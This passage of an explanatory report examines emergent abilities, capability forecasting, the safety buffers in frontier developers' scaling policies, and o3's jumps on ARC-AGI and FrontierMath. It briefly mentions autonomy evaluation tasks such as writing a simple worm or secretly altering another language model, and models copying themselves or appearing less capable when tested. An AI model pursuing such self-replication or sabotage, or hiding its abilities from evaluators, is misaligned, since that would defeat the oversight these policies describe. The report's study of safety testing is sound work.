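Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still at chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation because it didn't account for why the scores jumped or at what scale. Schaeffer argued the opposite strongly in public, telling Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Schaeffer's paper is more careful, and says that nothing in it should be read as claiming that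 language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### When the whole task has to succeed

In a Quanta Magazine article that Nautilus republished, Jason Wei defended the earlier reports, arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The same is true of many harms. If an attack on a computer network needs ten steps, a model that gets eight right usually achieves nothing. Raising its reliability per step from 80% to 99% makes a successful attack more than eight times as likely, and victims experience that increase even if a smoother metric shows only gradual improvement. Models' abrupt success at building software exploits in 2026 mattered in practice for the same reason.

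This answer is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic, and as with the 100-step task, the steadily improving score per step gives the warning. Suppose serious harm begins when the attack works a third of the time. A red line at 11% would leave little margin, because halving the error per step, from 20% to 10%, is about enough to raise the success rate from 11% to a third. A developer therefore needs the all-or-nothing score to decide where harm begins and the score per step to estimate how soon a model will reach that point.

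Even the all-or-nothing score can understate the risk if attackers can try again. With an 11% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a 68% chance of at least one success, though failed attempts may alert the defenders.

Scoring each step also requires knowing what the steps are, which is possible for the digits of a sum but not for a dangerous ability that no one has thought of. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out in the same article that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. That is a serious limitation for safety testing.

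### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later experiments found some thresholds that better scoring does not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. Performance improved from the start on eight sets, but on the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

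The researchers repeated the analysis of the exam questions using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure, and the threshold remained. They also found that the Brier score, which had smoothed away LaMDA's jumps, can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the task. On questions with four options, a model that knows nothing has an average Brier score of 1.5 if it picks an option at random with complete confidence, and 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly, where lower is better.

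The climb after the threshold was gradual, so for a safety margin this looks more like a slope change than a level shift. A developer who tests often during training could see the climb begin. But results from before the threshold don't indicate where it will be, and the value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on that text in that way.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models place on wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a 30% probability will get the question right if the other three have 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if one of them has 40%. Predicting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one.

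In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that luck explains some of the jumps. They trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any seen in training and a group that mostly could not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped.

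They saw the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting its last layers 80 times and retraining it on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies of the half-billion-parameter version scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while others reached 25% or more. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or better. The smaller version's copies still fell into two distinct groups under a continuous measure.

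Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so chance can make a moderate change in the odds of learning a skill look like a sudden jump. Suppose that 30% of training runs at one size would learn a skill, and 70% at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The smaller model's failure would be weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the skill.

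In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined the internals of models as they gained a skill. They studied Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved throughout training, using ten random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. When a model learned the task, its probability of giving the right answer jumped between one saved copy and the next.

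The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. The researchers inserted the patterns from just after the leap into the copy from just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the model already largely had the other things it needed.

According to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can unlock abilities that smaller models have but cannot otherwise use. A developer could therefore fine-tune today's model on a dangerous skill to get some idea of what a later model might do without fine-tuning.

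The experiments on random seeds mostly tested narrow skills, and some used models thousands of times smaller than frontier models. Nobody has repeated them with frontier models, which would cost too much to train dozens of times each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI had a practical reason to care about prediction. A training run as large as GPT-4's was too expensive to adjust by trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts made from much smaller models. The first was of the final loss on a collection of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the curve

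$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where *C* is training computation and *c* is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove. The models behind the fit used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it was highly accurate.

The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and OpenAI registered it before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate:

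$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Taking the logarithm solves the all-or-nothing problem because it turns *p*¹⁰ into ten times log *p*. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method works only for problems that every small model in the comparison solves at least once in many attempts. It therefore cannot predict abilities that the small models lack entirely, which are the ones that make people worry about emergence. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

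To people outside the company, GPT-4 looked like a large advance on GPT-3.5, its predecessor:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, out of 400 | 213 | 298 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |

The gains were uneven. The mathematics score is hard to interpret because OpenAI included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data. The best-known result was on the bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%. This change in rank makes the 85-point gain look larger than it was, because many human scores cluster in the middle.

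HumanEval is the most informative row. GPT-4's 19-point gain looked like a jump to outsiders, but OpenAI had come close to predicting the model's results on most of the problems. Whether an advance surprises someone depends partly on whether they have the results from smaller models. Regulators and rivals who see only finished products have much less warning than the developer.

### A year in the lead

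GPT-4 also stayed ahead for an unusually long time. Epoch AI found that it had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. Seventeen models led after GPT-4, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for GPT-4's long lead: GPT-4 was exceptional when it came out, and competition has since become much fiercer. The length of the lead can't distinguish between them, because it depends as much on rivals' speed as on the leader's advantage. It also doesn't measure GPT-4's jump in years of progress. That would require an earlier trend for comparison, and Epoch AI's public index has no scores for models from before 2023.

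The short leads since then also make the frontier seem to have moved more often than it did. Epoch AI counted any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when it was well within the margin of error. In mid-2026, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, while each model's uncertainty interval spanned more than ten points. Counting only statistically significant changes would make several of the later leads moderately longer.

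## Safety policies with built-in margins, 2023–2024

A safety rule that relied only on forecasts like OpenAI's for GPT-4 would miss any ability that smaller models lack entirely. In September 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals) proposed relying on tests instead in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Under this scheme, a developer states in advance which capabilities its current protections can handle and tests its models for anything beyond them. If a model goes past that point before better protections are ready, the developer stops.

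METR wasn't sure that anyone could build tests that would catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. A margin doesn't remove this difficulty, since a wider one brings earlier warnings but also more false ones.

Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such policy the same month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect that October. All four use effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) to decide when to test again.

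| Policy | When new tests are due | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6× effective compute |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | At any increase of more than 2× in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Every 6× in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6× effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
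| Anthropic, October 2024 | At 4× in effective compute, or after 6 months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | None |

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. In 2023 it placed Claude 2, then its latest model, at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised not to train a level 3 model until it had better security against theft, and not to deploy one until experts had tried hard to get dangerous help from it and failed.

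A model could pass level 3 before anyone noticed and stopped training, because developers train models in a few separate sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious test may need its own fine-tuning. Anthropic intended its warning tests to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach level 3. It made this buffer larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

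That explains why the buffer should exceed the interval, but Anthropic gave no calculation for either number. One reader asked why it had chosen 4× and pointed out that a model with three times GPT-4's training computation could then go untested. Anthropic expected that higher levels might need tests at every doubling. By contrast, the toxicologists' safety factor of 100 is the product of two factors of 10, each with a stated purpose.

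The link between the buffer and the tests was even weaker. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five provisional tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm or secretly altering another language model, each of which would take a human expert about two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the warning. Anthropic called this a conservative threshold that put the safety buffer into practice. Showing that it corresponded to a sixfold buffer would have required comparing models that passed half the tasks with level 3 models, none of which were known to exist.

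The test could at least detect unreliable abilities. If tries are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each try passes a task about 65% of the time. If all five tasks are equally hard for it, it will pass three or more, and trigger the warning, about 77% of the time.

If the stronger security was already in place when a warning came, Anthropic could activate it and continue training. Otherwise it had to pause and investigate, and its next step depended on what it found:

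| Finding | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|
| The test was too cautious, and the model is not close to level 3 | Write new tests and update the policy before resuming |
| The model is close to level 3 | Not resume until it has defined the next level and put its security measures in place |
| The model is already past level 3 | Lock down the weights immediately, consider deleting them, then revise the policy |
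| A deployed model can do more than earlier tests showed | Stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

Anthropic's policy treated a test as too cautious, and in need of correction, if its real buffer was greater than 6×. Nobody could yet measure the size of that buffer.

### Forecasts at OpenAI, equal steps at Google DeepMind

OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It promised to test as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including during training. Of the four policies, only OpenAI's listed an algorithmic breakthrough as a trigger for testing. Such a breakthrough can improve a model without extra computation.

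OpenAI relied on forecasts instead of a numerical buffer. If a model reached a high risk rating, or OpenAI predicted that it would, the company could not deploy it until safeguards had lowered the risk to medium. If the rating or forecast was critical, OpenAI could do only development work that made the model safer until safeguards had lowered the risk to high. OpenAI wanted forecasts because some protections, such as stronger security, take a long time to build.

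In one of its invented scenarios, the safety team discovers a much better way of prompting a model and now forecasts that the next model will reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. OpenAI then halts that model's training until it has adequate safeguards. This is in effect a six-month margin, but it exists only because the team predicted the danger. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the biggest danger of OpenAI's approach was failing to anticipate what comes next just when "something discontinuous happens". Unlike a forecast, a buffer can absorb a small jump that nobody predicted.

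Another early response, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework but then withdrew most of its praise because the thresholds appeared to be too high. If they were, the author wrote, that was "a fatal flaw". Testing at every doubling doesn't help if the threshold is set above the level at which harm begins.

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), published on 17 May, set out Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose heightened risk. One was the ability to fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations. Google DeepMind aimed to design warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6× effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of such a level. It chose this buffer to match the gap between rounds of testing.

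When a model triggered the warning tests, Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan. If safeguards weren't ready, it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as writing more precise warning tests. This obligation was looser than Anthropic's because Google DeepMind could respond by writing another test and continue. The framework was also still partly a plan, which Google DeepMind aimed to implement by early 2025.

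### How many tests fall inside a buffer

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so logarithms are needed to count the tests in a buffer. If a developer tests every time effective compute grows by a factor *k*, and the buffer is a factor *B*, the number of test intervals in the buffer is

$$n = \frac{\log B}{\log k}$$

Anthropic's first policy called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set a sixfold buffer, so an average of log 6 / log 4, or about 1.29, tests fall inside the buffer. At least one test always does, and a second does about 29% of the time, depending on where the first one falls. In the other 71% of cases, one faulty test is enough for a model to pass through the buffer undetected.

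In the worst case, a model is tested just short of the warning level, so the test triggers no response. By the next test, effective compute has grown fourfold, leaving only a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the danger level. In the earlier margin formula, a level shift and any test error can therefore together equal at most a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute.

Anthropic later published figures that allow a rough estimate of how long a sixfold buffer lasts. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024, training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had been worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements after training about 3-fold, which it called an informal estimate. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year, so a sixfold buffer lasts about six months. The next table shows how much of the buffer is left in the worst case, using the three companies' test intervals. OpenAI had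 no such buffer, so its row is hypothetical.

| Test interval | Intervals in a 6× buffer | Growth left when the warning comes | Time left at 35× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 2.58 | 3× | 3.7 months |
| 4× (Anthropic, 2023) | 1.29 | 1.5× | 1.4 months |
| 6× (Google DeepMind) | 1.00 | None | None |

Google DeepMind's buffer was just large enough for a test to give warning before a model became dangerous. It left no time to respond and no allowance for error, although a test that triggered earlier than planned would have provided some margin.

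These times are averages for the whole frontier, and a single training run can move much faster. Suppose a company's last model was just short of the warning level, and its next run uses ten times as much effective compute, spread evenly over 100 days. The new model reaches 4× on day 40, when a test is due, and 6× on day 60. In 2024 Anthropic hoped to finish a full round of tests and decide what to do within about a month. In this run that would be around day 70, which is too late unless training paused.

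The policies also counted growth in computation separately from improvements after training, and a developer could come close to both limits before testing. At Anthropic's informal figure of threefold a year, three months of such improvements amount to a factor of about 1.3. Multiplying that by just under 4× growth in effective compute gives 5.3×, which is still within a 6× buffer. With Google DeepMind's 6× interval, the total is about 7.9×, so a model could cross the whole buffer between two tests.

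### What the numbers took for granted

Measuring a buffer in effective compute makes sense only if dangerous abilities rise in step with effective compute. Anthropic's *UK AI Safety Summit* described the company's tests as taking place "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve". Anthropic proposed a model's loss as one measure of effective compute, but loss can miss the abrupt changes in individual skills that Ganguli and colleagues had warned about. The buffer could still work if the warning tests measured simpler skills that appear before the dangerous ones, and Anthropic chose its autonomy tasks with this in mind.

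A model's gain in a particular skill can differ from its general progress, as a June 2024 release showed. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in a test of fixing bugs or adding features in existing software, while Claude 3 Opus, the company's best model a few months before, solved 38%. Yet Anthropic judged that the new model had not reached the 4× threshold for a full round of tests.

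One reader thought this showed that the 4× interval was too large, since coding was relevant to the autonomy that Anthropic was worried about. The reader suggested that Anthropic publish predictions and reconsider the threshold if a model beat them by 10% or more on a dangerous skill. That would have been useful because it would have tested the assumption directly. But the result is only moderate evidence against the 4× interval, because the test used all-or-nothing scoring. It is also unclear whether Anthropic had predicted the gain.

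Readers also disagreed about what effective compute meant for a small model trained on unusually large amounts of text. Such a model might use three times as much computation as its predecessor and perform no better. The next model might use three times as much again but divide it efficiently between model size and data. If effective compute measures performance, the whole ninefold gain comes in the second step and triggers a test. If it measures adjusted computation, each step is only threefold and neither triggers a test, unless the developer counts from the last model it fully tested, as Anthropic's 2024 version required.

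The policies accounted for improvements after training mostly by tracking how much time had passed. Anthropic's first policy counted a model as level 3 if further work costing less than 1% of its training could bring it to that level. This rule covered known techniques, and the three-month tests were meant to catch new ones. Anthropic acknowledged that future improvements were hard to estimate and said that higher levels might need a wider buffer to allow for them. In 2024 it still had no way to convert these improvements into effective compute, so it counted calendar months. It also asked its testers to show only that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". The reasoning models of late 2024 soon tested that condition.

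METR's experiment with GPT-4 had already given some reason to think such gains could be large. The buffer would cover gradual improvements in fine-tuning, but a new technique that worked much better would cause a sudden jump, and none of the numbers included an allowance for one.

All three companies promised to test models at close to their full capability. In its first policy, Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computation per attempt at an autonomy task, roughly the cost of an expert's working day, and required people to read the records of failed attempts in case the test setup had caused the failure. It also warned that a model trained to refuse harmful requests might appear unable to carry them out.

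Testing fell short of this standard in practice. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged "significant under-elicitation" in its earlier tests, but added that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed the models over the thresholds because they were far enough below them. That is a reasonable defence of those results, but it depends on the models being far from the thresholds. A safety buffer of a factor of 1.5 can't absorb the same error when a model is close to one.

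### Why Anthropic dropped the number

After using its policy for a year, Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently and precisely how large a buffer to require. It also changed the testing interval from three months to six, because the tighter schedule had led its teams to focus on frequent testing instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

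The 2024 version required Anthropic to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below the threshold, rather than wait for the model to pass a fixed test. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, by strengthening its safeguards and checking the model against the next threshold. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures such as blocking some responses. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also promised not to train equally capable or stronger models until it had met the higher security standard.

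Anthropic also turned its old threshold for autonomy into a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks would now prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would not automatically require level 3 safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first had in mind were not dangerous enough to need those safeguards, which meant the original sixfold buffer had applied to a threshold the company later considered too low.

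Critics objected mainly to the looser schedule. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy* includes a complaint that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, instead of committing to one at least every six months. The new intervals would also have strained the old buffer. At Anthropic's own informal rate, six months of improvements after training add a factor of about 1.7, which combines with a 4× increase in effective compute to give 6.9×.

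The previous autumn, simeon_c (2023) had raised a broader objection in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, arguing that these policies lacked core parts of ordinary risk management and allowed companies to promise more than they delivered. Dropping the buffer partly answered this objection, since Anthropic no longer claimed a precision it couldn't support, but it also made the policy harder for outsiders to check. Under the 2023 rules, anyone who saw the results could check whether a model had passed half the tasks, whereas under the new rules the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether it was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) called for ways to hold developers responsible for accurate classifications, particularly to keep them from rating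 a dangerous model as safe.

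## Reasoning models on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, 2024–2026

Anthropic's revised policy, which made an exception for surprising advances after training, was about two months old when OpenAI announced such an advance on 20 December 2024. Its new reasoning model, o3, scored far above earlier language models on two very hard benchmarks, the ARC-AGI puzzles and the FrontierMath mathematics problems. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, only that September. The size of the jump later became harder to state, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and scored much lower.

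### What the two benchmarks contain

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer counts only if every square is right. The rules use simple ideas such as symmetry and counting, so people find most of them easy. Chollet wanted to test whether a system could learn something new, so each task has its own rule and memorised facts are little help.

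ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, runs an annual contest on these puzzles and also tests commercial models. Its main scores for these models come from a "semi-private" set of 100 tasks, which it doesn't publish but has to show to the companies' models during a test.

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason for up to a million tokens and run short Python programs. It then submits a function that returns its answer, usually a number or a formula, and a computer gives the answer one point or zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes problems ranging from undergraduate level in the lowest tier to research level in the highest.

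The FrontierMath problems were unpublished, and Epoch AI had reviewers check that shortcuts and pattern matching would not generally be enough to solve them. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which the average team solved 19% of a small selection of the problems, and all the teams together solved 35%. The post estimates that the most informative human baseline for the whole benchmark is between 30% and 50%.

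### ARC-AGI up to the o3 announcement

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI for years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to 0%, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 5%. Simple programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* gives 32% as the best score for o1 and its preview version. The researcher Jeremy Berman had reached 53% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by adding a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the most promising solutions.

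OpenAI asked ARC Prize to test o3 at two levels of computation. ARC Prize later named this version o3-preview.

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for 100 semi-private tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score on semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score on 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Estimated cost per semi-private task | $26 | $4,560 |

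o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample in both columns, so the larger budget allowed more attempts rather than longer reasoning in each one. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 arrived at a final answer from those attempts.

The costs are rough because o3-preview was not for sale, so ARC Prize estimated them from the prices of other models. It first put the smaller budget at $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, or about $17 each (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) put the two budgets at $200 and $20,000 a task, and the figures in the table date from a revision in December 2025. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task.

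ARC Prize called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". It was such an increase over earlier language models, but a much smaller step over the best systems of any kind, since Berman's method had reached 53%. ARC Prize also noted that combining many contest entries, each using little computation, could score 81% on another hidden set of tasks.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

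In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it returned answers to 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against relying on the 82% figure because earlier answers tended to be more accurate. If every missing answer counts as wrong, the score is about 30%.

OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 and o3-preview were different models. The released model could also interpret images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It could not use as much computation per answer as o3-preview. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on three quarters of ARC-AGI's public training tasks, but said it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark.

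ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new benchmark keeps the coloured grids, but its tasks require a solver to combine several rules or work out what a symbol stands for. The released o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average for ordinary people as 60%, and adds that every task had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. In December 2024, ARC Prize had guessed that o3 might score under 30% on the new benchmark even with a lot of computation.

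ARC-AGI-2 was too hard to register the earlier gain, so the collapse in scores doesn't mean that the gain was an illusion. In ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best*, Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that does not reason at length, scored 4.4% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored 49 points higher than Maverick on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3 points higher on ARC-AGI-2.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

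At the o3 announcement, Mark Chen of OpenAI said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath. According to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, he added that o3 had passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computation for each answer. Epoch AI ran its own test of the released o3 and published the results on 18 April 2025, according to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored around 10%.

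OpenAI had published a lower figure alongside the higher one in December. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI pointed out that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. Glazer didn't know what produced the higher scores, but listed extreme amounts of computation, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possibilities. The records of o3-mini's high-scoring run were extremely long and showed the model doing "a pretty good job" of catching its own mistakes.

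The more serious complaint concerned OpenAI's access to the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only on the day o3 was announced. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* asked for confirmation that OpenAI had used the problems only for a single evaluation.

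Two later results make it unlikely that OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems explains much of the progress. OpenAI's model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, and a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored far higher. In June 2026 the highest score belonged to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Epoch AI could not give Anthropic the problems without OpenAI's written permission. Neither result rules out that OpenAI used the problems in subtler ways in 2024, for example to choose between training methods.

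*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* raised a separate objection, that the scores were hard to interpret even if OpenAI had behaved perfectly. It argued that some problems had turned out to need few ideas and to be unexpectedly simple for an AI. A rise from 30% to 60% could mean that a model had become much better at mathematics, or it could mean very little if the model had only solved the remaining simple problems. Readers couldn't tell which, because they couldn't see the problems.

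### What caused the jump

The published scores allow a rough division of the jump on ARC-AGI. The next table measures each gain in percentage points and also in log-odds, which for a score *p* are

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

In the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the log-odds of a benchmark score rise linearly with capability, so the same gain in capability changes the percentage score less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the range.

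| System | Score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | | | |
| o1 | 32% | 27 | 2.2 | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 21 | 0.9 | A newer reasoning model |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 23 | 1.0 | Practice on public tasks, more computation, a different version |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 12 | 0.8 | More computation |

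Only the last row isolates a single cause, the number of samples. Using about 171 times as many samples cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. That is about 1.6 points for each doubling of computation, so more computation alone could not have raised a weak model's score very much. A safety test limited to six samples would still have missed the gain of about 12 points.

The effect of practice on the public tasks is much harder to measure. Those tasks exist for training and are separate from the scoring tasks, so practicing on them broke no rule. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3-preview without the practice. The nearest substitute is the released o3, which also differs in all the other ways that OpenAI listed. Those differences and the practice together account for 23 points, which is a loose upper limit on the effect of practice. The true effect could be larger if the released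 model had improved in other ways during the four months between the two versions.

The effects of reinforcement learning and computation at answering time are also hard to separate, because the training makes long reasoning useful to a model. ARC Prize argued that adding computation to GPT-4 could not have produced o3's results. Chollet argued that older models look up small memorised procedures and apply them, while o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning until it has built a procedure for the new task. ARC Prize presented the details of this search as speculation.

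These doubts least affect the part of the gain between o1 and the released o3, which is 21 points. Even so, ARC Prize thought the released model had probably been exposed to some of the puzzles indirectly, since they are on the internet. o3 also improved on tasks other than puzzles. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* lists a rise from 48.9% for o1 to 71.7% for the December version of o3 on a test of real software engineering tasks.

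### How much o1 had already shown

The jump on ARC-AGI looked dramatic partly because scores on that benchmark rise steeply with capability. The score went from 32% for o1 to 75.7% for o3-preview with the smaller budget, a gain of 1.9 in log-odds. Given ARC-AGI's slope on Epoch AI's index, that gain corresponds to a little over nine points on the index. WeirdML has a flatter slope, so the same nine points would raise a score of 39% to about 57%. A gain of 18 percentage points in three months would still have been a very good result, but it would have looked less like a break with the past. The conversion also overstates o3-preview's capability, since some of its score came from practice and repeated sampling.

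The earlier step from GPT-4o to o1 was larger in log-odds, at 2.2. Another step of the same size would have given o1's successor a score of 81%, between o3-preview's two results. Nobody had good grounds to predict that from so few data points, but the scores of o1 and its preview version were enough to show that the years of slow progress had ended.

There was no such warning in the FrontierMath scores. OpenAI had already released o1 when Chen said that all available models scored below 2%. Scores that close to zero don't show whether any of the models was nearly able to solve the problems.

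Test dates matter here as well. A developer that tested GPT-4o in May 2024 and did not test again until December would have seen ARC-AGI scores jump from 5% to 76%. By testing o1's preview version in September, it would have seen the change underway about three months before the larger step in percentage points.

The timing of progress also depends on which version of o3 is counted. With the December 2024 version, which scored 25%, FrontierMath scores jumped by 23 points within weeks of the benchmark's launch and then rose by about 16 during 2025. With the April 2025 version, which scored 10%, scores rose modestly at first and then by about 31 points in eight months. People outside OpenAI could use only the April version, so they saw a more gradual change. A safety margin also has to hold for the model inside the company, at least where the danger is theft or the model's own behaviour.

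### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

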